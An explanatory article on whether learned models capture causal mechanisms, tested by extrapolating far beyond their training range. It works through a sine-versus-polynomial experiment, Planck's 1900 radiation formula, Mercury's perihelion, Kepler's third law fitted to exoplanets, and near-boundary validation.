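# Testing whether learned models recover causal mechanisms by extrapolating far beyond their training range

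## What the test is, and why a good fit inside the training range cannot replace it

A learned model is a function that a computer program has adjusted until its outputs match a set of examples. Researchers usually judge such a model by its error on new examples of the same kind. But in science and engineering, people often want a model to stay accurate in unrecorded conditions. Then it matters whether the model has captured the process that produces the data or only a regularity that happens to hold among the examples and fails elsewhere. A common way to find out is to run the model far outside the conditions of its training data and measure its error.

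In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on noisy data from the curve A cos(Bx) + Cx + D, a wave added to a sloping line, using values of x between 20 and 40. They repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points and scored each resulting network on the full range from 0 to 50. All the networks fit the training data well, with little difference between them, but their root-mean-square errors on the full range ran from about 29 to 185, with an average of about 67. The scores between 20 and 40 therefore gave almost no basis for choosing among the networks. Kutz and colleagues also warn that retraining until a good score turns up, and then reporting that score, gives a misleading picture of the method.

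The *training range* is the range of inputs that the training data cover, here 20 to 40. *Far extrapolation* is prediction well outside that range. *In-range error* and *out-of-range error* are the prediction errors on new data inside and outside the range. In most papers, these are called ID (in-distribution) and OOD (out-of-distribution) error.

A *mechanism* here is the process that generates the data, described fully enough to predict the outcome when someone changes one of its parts from outside (an *intervention*). A *pattern* is a regularity that fits the training data but may not hold when conditions change. The standard example is Ptolemy's astronomy, which described the planets' paths as circles riding on circles. An astronomer can adjust such circles to match almost any repeating path, but can't use them to predict the path of a rocket. People could calculate that path from Newton's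 laws, and so plan a moon landing before anyone had made one.

### How far is far

How far a test extrapolates is measured differently for different tasks. The simplest measure is a ratio of values, so a tenfold extrapolation uses an input ten times the largest one in training. For text, sums and other sequences, the usual measure is length. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of 512 positions and, in the longest test, had them continue for another 4,096, eight times the training length. Distance can also be measured by the size of a system, as when a model trained on three interacting bodies must predict thirty.

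A change of conditions is harder to quantify. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) give the example of a network that has seen only smooth, laminar fluid flow. It predicts turbulent flow very badly, while the Navier-Stokes equation, the standard law of fluid motion, covers both. Sometimes the change can be measured against the spread of the training data. Aguilar and colleagues trained an image classifier to find tumours in stained tissue from three hospitals and tested it on a hospital with a different staining protocol. The average colours of the new images lay 3.0 training standard deviations from those of the old, and the classifier's score (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.998 to 0.754. A correction based on how dyes absorb light cut the distance to 0.4 standard deviations and raised the score to 0.984. The distance therefore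 depends on how the inputs are described, and changing the description can turn an extrapolation into something close to an ordinary prediction.

The boundary of the training range is hard to define when there are many input variables. One natural definition is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. But *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) notes that in high dimensions most test points fall outside the hull, so most predictions would count as extrapolation. It is therefore more useful to report how far a test point is from the training data than to label it "inside" or "outside".

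### A sine wave and its near-double

The clearest demonstration of why in-range fit is not enough uses a curve from school mathematics. The function sin(x) has a polynomial approximation, its degree-9 Taylor polynomial:

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial differ by at most about 1% of the sine's average size. The sine is 0 at both x = π and x = 3π, while the polynomial rises from about 0.007 to about 796. Two processes are *observationally equivalent* on a range when their data there agree to within a stated tolerance. The sine and the polynomial meet this definition between −π and π for a tolerance of about 1%.

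Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on 128 noise-free points of the sine function between −π and π, then tested it from π to 3π. The farthest test input is three times the largest training input, or about five standard deviations from the centre of the training data. They ran the experiment with two *feature maps*, which are transformations applied to the inputs before the model receives them. One gave the network x itself, and the other gave it the pair (sin x, cos x). Both versions had an in-range error of 0.3%. Out of range, the error was 155.9% with raw x and 0.3% with the pair. These percentages compare the average miss with the average size of the true values, so the raw-x network did worse out of range than a model that always predicts zero, which would have an error of 100%.

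The pair works because sin x and cos x are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and x and x + 2π land on the same point. Every test input lands on a part of the circle that the training inputs already cover, so the network doesn't have to extrapolate. It succeeds largely because people chose a map that repeats every 2π, as the sine does. The same map would have made the network fail if the true function were the polynomial, against which the same predictions are off by 99.8%.

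Without the map, the network's behaviour past π comes from its *inductive bias*, the kind of function a learning method tends to pick when the data allow several. This network uses tanh units, which flatten out for large inputs, and Dakhmouche and Gorji prove that such networks approach a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training range. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), networks of ReLU units, another common type, instead continue in straight pieces and produce answers there as readily as on familiar inputs. Nothing in the output shows where the training data ended. Aguilar and colleagues also trained the tanh network on points from the polynomial. It again levelled off outside the training range and matched neither function, and its errors there barely changed, at 154.3% against the sine and 100.5% against the polynomial.

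Large pretrained models show the same dependence. TabPFN handles tables of data, and TimesFM forecasts time series. The experimenters changed only the form of the input to each model, not its weights.

| Model, with data from the sine | Out-of-range error, raw input | Out-of-range error with sin x and cos x |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
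| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

TimesFM is only an apparent exception. It continued the sine wave fairly well with no help, but when the experimenters gave it nearly the same data from the polynomial, it again continued with something close to a sine. Its error in that second run was 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial, the true source. Its training has apparently biased it strongly toward repetition. Testing it only on the sine would have produced a *false pass*, the term used here for a model that extrapolates correctly although it lacks the mechanism.

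The opposite mistake, a *false failure*, occurs when a model extrapolates badly, or gets a bad score, for some reason other than lacking the mechanism. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues drew noisy data from an exponential curve that quadruples with each step of x. They trained on x from 1 to 2 and tested up to 10. A straight-line fit to the logarithm of the data has exactly the right form for this curve, but it still missed by 12.8% on average because small errors in the fitted slope compound. If the slope is 1% too steep, the prediction at x = 10 is about 13% too high. A strict pass mark would fail this model even though its only error is a slightly wrong constant.

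A model with a wrong constant can also fit better inside the training range than the correct model. In a two-dimensional variant of the sine task, a periodic feature map with a frequency 10% too low had a lower in-range error than the correct map (0.004 against 0.008), but its out-of-range error was more than 30 times the correct map's.

### How well any test inside the range can do

A natural reply is that a cleverer analysis of the in-range data would pick out the true process. Aguilar and colleagues put a ceiling on this with a result they call Proposition 1. Suppose there are two candidate processes, P₁ and P₂, and the analyst knows both exactly. Let ε be an upper limit on the root-mean-square gap between them over the training range. The analyst has n samples from one of the two, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and must name the source. Whatever procedure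 T the analyst uses, its chance of being right in the less favourable of the two cases satisfies

min over k of Pr[T names P_k when P_k is the source] ≤ Φ(√n · ε / (2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Φ(0) is 50%, the score of a coin toss.

The lower of the two probabilities of being right is at most their average, so it is enough to bound the average. For a fixed set of n inputs, P₁ and P₂ each predict a list of n outputs. With noise added, these become two Gaussian distributions with the same spread and with centres a distance S apart. S² is the sum of the squared gaps between the two predictions at the sampled inputs. The best rule picks the nearer centre and is right with probability Φ(S/2σ). This probability is concave in S², and S² averages at most nε² over random draws of the inputs, so the average probability of being right is at most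 Φ(ε√n/2σ).

With n = 100 measurements, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, √n · ε / (2σ) is 0.25, and Φ(0.25) is about 60%. Even an analyst who knows both candidates fully can therefore identify the right one at most about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For the sine and its polynomial, the gap is only about 0.0016, which lowers the limit to about 52% at the same noise and sample size. Any procedure would need at least roughly 100,000 samples to reach 90% on that pair. The same limit applies to choosing between candidates by training loss, error on held-out data from the same range, or cross-validation.

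When noise is low or samples are plentiful, the right-hand side of the bound approaches 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. This happens in the noise-free sine experiment, where exact measurements could in principle distinguish the sine from the polynomial at once. The proposition therefore does not explain why the network failed there. The network failed because its training procedure never compared those two functions and produced a third one instead.

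Even with little noise, ordinary model selection can go wrong. Aguilar and colleagues sampled the sine between −π and 0 with noise of 0.01 and compared four candidates: a fit on sin x and cos x, polynomials of degree 7 and degree 9, and a straight line. They chose among them by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on four fifths of the data and scores it on the remaining fifth. It picked the correct candidate, the fit on sin x and cos x, in 244 of 300 draws. It picked the degree-7 polynomial in 37 draws, the degree-9 polynomial in 19, and the straight line in none. Cross-validation ruled out the line because it fit visibly badly, but sometimes chose a polynomial because all the held-out data came from the range where the polynomials nearly agree with the sine. Scoring the candidates on data from just beyond that range worked better.

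### Older forms of the problem

David Hume described this difficulty in 1739, when he argued that inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones rest on the assumption that nature stays uniform. As Henderson explains in *The Problem of Induction*, Hume held that pure reasoning cannot establish this assumption, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. For example, logic alone does not guarantee that the next loaf of bread will nourish people just because earlier loaves did. Experience cannot establish the assumption either, because any argument from past experience to the future already depends on it.

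Nelson Goodman illustrated the point with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is first examined before some future time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but one first examined after t would have to be blue to be grue. One objection is that the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman answered that a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, replies that this symmetry holds only in contrived settings. In practice, other facts about the world distinguish green from grue, and a good account of induction may use them. That reply seems right, and it also applies to the sine. Knowledge from outside the sample, for example that the data come from something that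 swings or rotates, lets us choose between models that fit the sample equally well.

Goodman (1984) also held that an induction from the wrong categories is invalid even when its conclusion turns out true, which is close to what happens in a false pass.

In the 1990s David Wolpert and others stated the problem mathematically in the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. Any method of predicting each morning from the ones before is right every time in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every time in the remaining one. Averaged over all eight, every method is right half the time. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization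 Requires Universal Induction*, add that past success cannot justify favouring a method, because using results on earlier problems to infer which methods will work is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it. On their account the inductive bias has to come from somewhere other than the data.

The no free lunch theorems are less damaging than they sound. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving every possible history equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the related empirical argument that almost all data drawn with equal weights would barely compress, while real datasets compress very well. Methods that favour structure do better in the real world because the world has structure.

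This defence helps much more inside the training range than outside it. Aguilar and colleagues point out that the sine and its polynomial are both smooth and both have short formulas, so assuming smoothness or simplicity in general does not rule out either. The formula "sin(x)" is the shorter of the two if the language has a symbol for the sine. In a language with only addition, multiplication and constants, the five-term polynomial is short, but the exact sine has no finite formula. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the length of a description generally depends on the language. A researcher who chooses a feature map, a network type or a list of permitted terms is choosing that language, often without evidence about which one suits the world beyond the data.

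An extrapolation test supplies some of that evidence, but its score still needs interpreting. In every case that follows, we need to ask whether a model could have passed the test without learning the mechanism, and whether a model that had learned it could have failed.

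## The radiation formulas of 1900, where a fitted curve extrapolated before it was explained

In the 1890s, physicists wanted a formula for how the intensity of the radiation from a hot body depends on wavelength and temperature. Gustav Kirchhoff had shown around 1860 that the radiation inside a closed cavity at one temperature doesn't depend on the material of the walls. A small hole in such a cavity closely approximates a *black body*, an ideal object that absorbs all the radiation falling on it. Hoffmann's *On the Experimental Context of Planck's Foundation of Quantum Theory* traces the decisive measurements to the national standards laboratory in Berlin, where physicists built these cavities partly because the lighting industry needed a reliable unit of brightness.

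### Wien's formula at long wavelengths

In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed the formula

E = C λ⁻⁵ exp(−c/λT),

where E is the intensity at wavelength λ, T is the absolute temperature, and C and c are constants. It agreed with all the measurements of the time. Max Planck, a theorist in Berlin, then tried to put it on firmer ground. Klein (1961), in *Max Planck and Beginnings of the Quantum Theory*, recounts that by 1899 Planck thought the formula followed necessarily from electromagnetic theory and the second law of thermodynamics, the principle that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Any limits to the formula would then also be limits to the second law.

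That agreement came mostly from short wavelengths. In February 1899 Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim reported measurements up to 6 micrometres (µm) that showed signs of deviations, and by November they considered the deviations systematic. Friedrich Paschen in Hannover still found good agreement, so the question stayed open for most of another year.

The formula that replaced Wien's, and that physicists still use, adds only a "−1":

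E = C λ⁻⁵ / (exp(c/λT) − 1).

Let x = c/λT, or hν/kT in modern notation, where ν is the frequency, h is Planck's constant and k is Boltzmann's constant. Short wavelengths and low temperatures give a large x. With the same constants in both formulas, the ratio of Wien's value to Planck's is e⁻ˣ(eˣ − 1), or 1 − e⁻ˣ. Wien's value is 0.7% low at x = 5, near the peak of the spectrum, and 37% low at x = 1. At x = 0.1 it is less than a tenth of the true value.

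An experimenter can hide part of this error by adjusting c. In Wien's formula, the logarithm of E at a fixed wavelength, plotted against 1/T, is a straight line with slope −c/λ. The slope of Planck's formula is steeper by a factor of 1/(1 − e⁻ˣ), so fitting Wien's formula to radiation that obeys Planck's gives a constant of about c/(1 − e⁻ˣ). Rubens and Kurlbaum (1901), in *On the Heat-Radiation of Long Wave-Length Emitted by Black Bodies*, list the values of c that Lummer and Pringsheim needed. The bottom row of the table below gives the values expected at 1,100 °C, the middle of the temperature range in the February 1899 experiments.

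| Wavelength (µm) | 1.2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c needed to fit Wien's formula (µm·K) | 13,900 | 14,500 | 15,000 | 15,400 | 16,400 |
| c expected if Planck's formula is true (µm·K) | 14,390 | 14,470 | 14,840 | 15,520 | 16,410 |

Wien's formula still described the data at each of these wavelengths taken alone, but the supposed constant c drifted between them, which was a warning sign. At 12.3 µm no single value worked even approximately, and c had to rise from 14,200 to 24,000 as the temperature increased. Another physicist, H. Beckmann, had measured waves of 24 to 32 µm and matched them to Wien's formula with c = 26,000. Rubens and Kurlbaum attribute that fit to his narrow range of temperatures.

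In the summer of 1900, Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum tripled the largest value of λT that earlier experimenters had reached, which took x down to about 0.16. They isolated waves of 51.2 µm by reflecting radiation several times from rock salt, which reflects strongly only in a narrow band of the infrared, so almost no other radiation remained. They then measured the intensity of these waves at temperatures from −188 °C to 1,500 °C. The table gives the deflections of their measuring instrument in millimetres, with zero set at 20 °C. They scaled each formula to match the data at 1,000 °C.

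| | −188 °C | 500 °C | 1,500 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | −20.6 | 64.5 | 196.8 |
| Wien | −107.5 | 96 | 147.5 |
| Thiesen | −40 | 77 | 175 |
| Rayleigh | −19 | 62.5 | 202 |
| Lummer and Jahnke | −24.5 | 65.5 | 198 |
| Planck | −21.9 | 63.8 | 200 |

On this scale, Wien's formula levels off at 194 no matter how hot the body gets. The measured deflection had already reached 194 at 1,474 °C, and the measured intensity was rising in proportion to the temperature.

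### Planck's interpolation

Rubens visited Planck on 7 October 1900 and told him about this result, twelve days before Kurlbaum presented it in public. Planck used those days to look for a new formula.

He didn't fit the intensity curve directly. His theory described the radiation through its exchange of energy with simple electrical oscillators, and he worked with the entropy S of one oscillator as a function of its energy U. The useful quantity was R = −1/(d²S/dU²). Wien's formula makes R proportional to U, while an intensity proportional to temperature makes R proportional to U². Planck (1920), in *The Genesis and Present State of Development of the Quantum Theory*, recalled that he saw no better course than to add the two terms together, which gives

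d²S/dU² = −α / (U(β + U)).

For small U the first term of R dominates and Wien's formula returns. For large U the second dominates. The slope dS/dU equals 1/T, so integrating once gives 1/T = (α/β) ln(1 + β/U), and solving for U gives

U = β / (exp(β/αT) − 1).

Wien's earlier displacement law then requires β to be proportional to the frequency. Converting from frequency to wavelength gives the formula with the "−1".

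Planck (1900) presented his radiation formula on 19 October in *On an Improvement of Wien's Equation for the Spectrum*. He wrote that he had started to construct "completely arbitrary" expressions for the entropy that satisfied thermodynamics and electromagnetic theory, and he recommended the one behind this formula for its simplicity. The paper does not use energy quanta or offer a new account of how matter emits radiation.

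Rubens found that the formula agreed with all his data. This was only partly a test of extrapolation, because Planck had built the long-wave behaviour into the formula after hearing about it from Rubens. Its predictions between the two limits were riskier. Rubens and Kurlbaum soon added measurements at 8.85 µm, where x is about 0.9 at 1,500 °C and neither limiting formula is accurate, and these supported their earlier conclusions. According to *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026), the formula also agreed with later measurements at still longer wavelengths.

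The correct formula also briefly appeared to fail. Planck (1943) recalled in *The history of the discovery of the physical quantum of action* that Lummer and Pringsheim at first reported deviations from it, then withdrew the objection when they found an error in their calculation.

### Whether the formula already contained the mechanism

In October 1900 the formula looked like a false pass. It gave the right values far from the data that had supported Wien, and nobody could say what process produced them. A rival formula strengthens this reading. Lummer and Eugen Jahnke had proposed

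E = C T λ⁻⁴ exp(−(b/λT)^1.3),

with an exponent of 1.3 chosen solely to fit the data. Rubens and Kurlbaum found it nearly as accurate as Planck's and preferred Planck's because it was simpler. The two were close to observationally equivalent over the range of the experiments, so success at long wavelengths could not show which was right. They separate at the other end of the spectrum. If both agree at the peak, then at x = 20, which corresponds to blue light from a body at about 1,500 K, the Lummer-Jahnke formula gives only about an eighth of Planck's value.

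Simplicity was not a dependable guide either. Planck had long favoured Wien's formula because making R proportional to U is the simplest possible choice.

The case against calling it a false pass rests on what physicists later found in the formula. Planck started looking for a physical derivation at once and had one by December. He divided the total energy of N oscillators into P equal portions of size ε and counted the (N + P − 1)! / (P!(N − 1)!) ways to distribute them. When he took the entropy as k times the logarithm of that count, he got exactly the entropy his October formula required, provided that ε = hν. The derivation also gave the fitted constants a physical meaning. Planck used k to calculate the charge of the electron as 4.69 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units, and Rutherford and Geiger later obtained 4.65 × 10⁻¹⁰ by counting alpha particles. This comparison tested Planck's physical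 interpretation of the constants, which radiation measurements at longer wavelengths could not do.

Albert Einstein showed that Planck's formula conflicts with classical physics even without a derivation. Büttner, Renn and Schemmel describe his argument about a movable mirror inside a cavity of radiation in *Exploring the Limits of Classical Physics*. Radiation pressure slows the mirror, while random fluctuations in the pressure keep it moving. In thermal equilibrium the two effects must balance, so Planck's formula determines how large the fluctuations are. Classical waves produce fluctuations of a different size.

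But Planck's December derivation did not settle the mechanism. In a 1931 letter quoted in Physics World's *Max Planck*, he called the energy quanta "a purely formal assumption" to which he had given little thought. *Between classical and quantum* summarises the view of historians that Planck was at best agnostic about whether an oscillator's energy really came in steps, and that Einstein was the one who recognised the break with classical physics. Planck said in 1920 that even a perfectly accurate radiation formula would have limited value if it were only a lucky interpolation. He said the quantum gained acceptance because it helped explain other phenomena, such as the heat capacity of solids and the release of electrons from metals by light.

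The October formula seems to have got one consequence of the mechanism right. It gave the correct intensity for any temperature and wavelength in equilibrium because the true process yields that form. This makes it a better case than TimesFM, which continued a sine wave even when its data came from a polynomial. But the formula could not predict what happens when someone shines light of a chosen colour on a metal, which is the kind of prediction a mechanism should support. In October 1900, a physicist could not have determined from the long-wave data alone whether the formula was a convenient curve or a sign of new physics.

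Classical physics was correct over part of the spectrum. In June 1900 Lord Rayleigh argued from classical equipartition, which assigns every mode of vibration the same average energy, that intensity should be proportional to temperature at long wavelengths. Rubens and Kurlbaum confirmed this within months. *Steps to the Planck Function* gives the classical expression as the limit of Planck's formula for small x. The ratio of the classical value to Planck's is (eˣ − 1)/x, so the classical value is 5% too high at x = 0.1 and about 29 times too high at x = 5. Rayleigh suspected that equipartition would hold only for long waves, and multiplied his formula by an exponential factor to reduce it at short ones. His reasoning gave a correct prediction outside the measured range, even though the theory he used fails badly at short wavelengths.

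### Newton's law, Neptune and Vulcan

Newton's law of gravity is the best-known example of a successful law with a limited domain. It describes the motions of the planets very accurately, but Mercury departs from it slightly. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun, its *perihelion*, moves forward by about 5,600 arcseconds per century as seen from the Earth (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis and the pull of the other planets account for all but about 43 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the unexplained part is roughly a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit.

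The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found this discrepancy in 1859. *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011) reconstructs how he obtained a value of 38.3 arcseconds from records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun. He had already dealt with a similar problem when Uranus strayed from its calculated path. He kept Newton's law and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of his prediction (*The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, 2024).

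Le Verrier tried the same explanation for Mercury and proposed a planet closer to the Sun, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, and *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) reports that some believed they had seen it. No such planet exists. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that Vulcan would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass, which would have made it bright enough for people to notice in antiquity.

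Both predictions depended on the law of gravity and a list of the bodies in the solar system, so a wrong prediction showed that the law or the list was wrong, but not which. For Uranus the list was incomplete, and rejecting Newton's law would have been a false failure. For Mercury the law was wrong. The size of the error did not distinguish the two cases, and Le Verrier's earlier success made another planet the natural guess for Mercury. Astronomers needed separate evidence to decide, and it came from telescope searches that found Neptune but never found Vulcan.

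*Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* describes the other approach, which was to change the law of gravity. The American astronomer Asaph Hall noted that Mercury's orbit would fit if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. For a nearly circular orbit, a force proportional to 1/rⁿ advances the perihelion by about π(n − 2) radians per orbit when n is close to 2. Hall's exponent, which he tuned to Mercury, gives 0.10 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 per century (415 orbits). But the formula gives the same advance per orbit at any distance from the Sun, so it goes wrong on other planets. It predicts about 10 arcseconds per century for the Earth, while Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, gives 3.8 for the Earth and 42.98 for Mercury, with no constant adjusted to fit either planet.

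Where gravity is weak and speeds are far below that of light, relativity gives almost the same predictions as Newton's law, much as Planck's formula approaches Wien's when x is large. Newton's law is therefore still accurate enough for most calculations of planetary motion. But astronomers could not have told from its success with the outer planets how close to the Sun it would stop being exact.

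## Kepler's third law fitted to close-in exoplanets and tested on wider orbits

Kepler's third law relates the time a planet takes to go around its star to the size of its orbit. Johannes Kepler published it in 1619 as a regularity among the planets of the solar system, and Newton later derived it from his law of gravity. For a planet much lighter than its star,

T² = 4π²a³ / (GM),

where T is the period, a is the semi-major axis (half the long diameter of the orbit), M is the mass of the star and G is the gravitational constant. With T in years, M in solar masses and a in astronomical units (AU, the Earth's average distance from the Sun), this becomes T = a^1.5 · M^−0.5.

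Aguilar and colleagues tested whether learned models could extrapolate Kepler's third law to wider orbits. Using exoplanets from NASA's Exoplanet Archive, they trained on the 1,881 with orbits smaller than 0.5 AU and tested on 481 between 0.5 and 20 AU. The widest test orbits could be 40 times the size of the largest training orbit. Around a star like the Sun, a planet at 0.5 AU takes 129 days to complete an orbit, and one at 20 AU takes 89 years.

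The table compares four models, each with two forms of input. SINDy builds a formula from a few terms chosen from a fixed list. Each error is again the average miss divided by the average true value, so planets with long periods count most.

| Model | In-range error, a and M | Out-of-range error, a and M | In-range error, log a and log M | Out-of-range error, log a and log M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
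| Linear regression | 26.0% | 63.1% | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| SINDy | 13.5% | 165.2% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Tanh network | 6.9% | 79.0% | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| TabPFN | 4.4% | 70.3% | 4.3% | 27.6% |

Linear regression on the logarithms did no worse on wide orbits than on close ones. Other failures on wide orbits were hard to predict from the in-range errors. TabPFN's in-range error was 4.3% or 4.4% whether the experimenters took the logarithm of both inputs, one or neither. Its error on wide orbits was 20.8% with the logarithm of the semi-major axis a alone, and over 7,000% with the logarithm of the stellar mass M alone.

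### What the logarithms do

Taking logarithms of both sides of the law gives

log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M.

On these axes, the law is a plane, so a linear regression fits only two slopes and a constant. Their values, fitted to the close-in planets, also determine the prediction at 20 AU. The fitted slopes were 1.493 and −0.493, compared with 1.5 and −0.5 in theory.

If the first exponent is 0.007 too low, the predicted period is too short by about 1.6% (a factor of 10^−0.007) after a tenfold increase in a, and by about 2.6% after a fortyfold increase. A slope error caused much larger prediction errors in the exponential curve described earlier, because its effect grew with the distance itself rather than with the logarithm of the distance.

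The network received the same logarithms, but its predictions were still off by 60.9%. In the sine experiment, the pair (sin x, cos x) mapped every test input onto training inputs, but logarithms only shorten the gap between the two. Since log 20 is still well beyond log 0.5, the network had to extrapolate, and how it did so depended on the type of units it contained.

### How ordinary networks continue

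Tanh networks level off outside the training range, while ReLU networks continue in straight lines. The exoplanet network used tanh units. If its predicted period levelled off at 129 days, the period at the training boundary, its prediction for a planet at 2 AU would be an eighth of the true period.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that ReLU networks become nearly linear just outside their training data. There, a straight line fitted to the networks' predictions along any direction from the origin explained more than 99% of their variation. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They could extrapolate a linear function, provided that the training data covered all directions from the origin. Fixing one input or restricting some inputs to one sign in the training data made the errors much larger. Because Kepler's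 law is linear in logarithms, a ReLU network with logarithmic inputs and outputs might have extrapolated it better than the tanh network did.

Neither kind can continue a periodic function indefinitely, as Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda showed in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020). They proposed a unit called Snake, which computes x + sin²(ax)/a, and proved that a wide enough network of such units can approximate any well-behaved periodic function on the entire number line. This guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the frequency a in Snake networks often went to its maximum and missed the correct values. Dakhmouche and Gorji instead combined subnetworks of different depths. This cut the mean squared error beyond the training range from 1.172 to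 0.082 on a sine, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a tanh curve, which suited the standard network's bias.

For images and text, inputs farther from the training range are usually less like the training data rather than larger. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, across eight datasets, predictions drift toward the best single guess a model could make without using the input as inputs become less familiar. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant terms dominated the output. This makes a classifier less confident, which is often the safer way to fail, though the pattern did not hold for inputs designed to fool the network.

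### Extrapolating from the noise

A different assumption about noise lets the data constrain the curve beyond the training range. Most regression methods assume Y = g(X) + η, which adds the noise η to the output of the curve g, so the responses contain no information about g outside the range of X. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) assumes Y = g(X + η), which adds the noise to the input instead. If the largest recorded input is 2 and the noise adds 0.3, the response is the curve's value at 2.3.

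For this to help, g must be strictly monotone, for example always increasing. The highest responses at X = 2 then come from the largest values of η, and each quantile of the responses gives the value of g at a known quantile of the shifted inputs. Fitting only the average response would discard this information, so engression fits the whole distribution. More noise makes it extrapolate better, but the responses carry information about g only as far beyond the training range as the noise extends, so the method is better suited to modest extrapolation than to a fortyfold one.

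### Three conditions, and maps that are partly right

Aguilar and colleagues conclude that extrapolation requires a representation that matches the process, a model class that can express what remains to be learned, and training data that cover the transformed inputs well enough.

Their chemistry experiment separates the first two. It simulates two substances with concentrations x₁ and x₂, each changing at the rate

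dxᵢ/dt = F − Bxᵢ − Rxᵢxⱼ,

where F is a constant inflow, B sets the outflow and R sets the speed of the reaction between them. Training used concentrations between 0.4 and 1.2, and testing covered the rest of the range from 0 to 2. A network given the raw concentrations had an error of 0.5% in range and 24.4% out of range. Linear regression on the terms 1, xᵢ and xᵢxⱼ recovered F, B and R exactly and had no error anywhere. A network given those same terms still missed by 16.9%, because nothing in its design favoured the simple sum that the regression assumed.

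Linear regression is not always more accurate than a neural network. For the curve sin(x)cos(2x), with the sines and cosines of x and 2x as inputs, linear regression had an error of about 82% and a network had an error of 2.5%. Linear regression did poorly because the target is a product of two inputs, not a weighted sum.

Covering the training range takes many more points as the number of variables grows. In a synthetic task with four periodic variables that all interact, a network with the correct feature map did worse than a constant guess when trained on 81 points. With 256 points it explained about two thirds of the variation, and with 625 about 99%. Aguilar and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 4 to the power of the number of variables, which is 65,536 points for eight. Training data can also lack combinations of values, as in Xu and colleagues' example of a photo collection in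 which camels appear only in deserts. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4. In the features it learned, those digits formed separate clusters, while the digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed together.

A feature map that is only partly right can lead to larger extrapolation errors than no map at all. In another task with four coupled periodic variables, the out-of-range error was 0.353 with raw inputs, between 0.50 and 0.60 with the correct map on one, two or three variables, and 0.009 with the correct map on all four. For the exoplanets, the error also depended on which input was mapped correctly. Taking the logarithm of a alone cut linear regression's out-of-range error from 63.1% with raw inputs to 14.1%, while taking the logarithm of M alone raised it above 9,999%.

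### Choosing a model with a strip of data beyond the range

An analyst who doesn't know the right map can compare several by *near-boundary validation*:

1. Set aside a strip of data at the edge of the available range.
2. Fit every candidate on the remaining data.
3. Measure each candidate's error on the strip.
4. Choose the one with the smallest error.

With the exoplanets, this could mean fitting on orbits up to 0.3 AU and scoring on those between 0.3 and 0.5 AU.

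Aguilar and colleagues tested near-boundary validation on the noisy sine data described earlier, with training points from −π to 0 and a strip from 0 to π. It picked the correct candidate in all 300 draws, against 81.3% for cross-validation, but the strip was as wide as the training range and gave the method a great deal of extra information. With a strip only 0.6% as wide as the training range, it was right in 57% to 69% of draws, worse than cross-validation. At 5% of the width, it was right in 82% of draws with 25 points and 90% with 100. At 20%, it was right in about 99%.

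Near-boundary validation depends on how clearly the candidates' predictions differ on the strip. Let Δ be the root-mean-square gap between two known candidates there, n the number of points and σ the noise. The best possible test picks the right candidate with probability Φ(√n · Δ / (2σ)), and the same expression limits tests inside the training range. Across 144 combinations of width, sample size and noise, near-boundary validation beat cross-validation in all 71 where √n · Δ / σ was at least 6, and in only 4 of the other 73. It can't help choose between candidates that agree on the strip and differ only beyond it.

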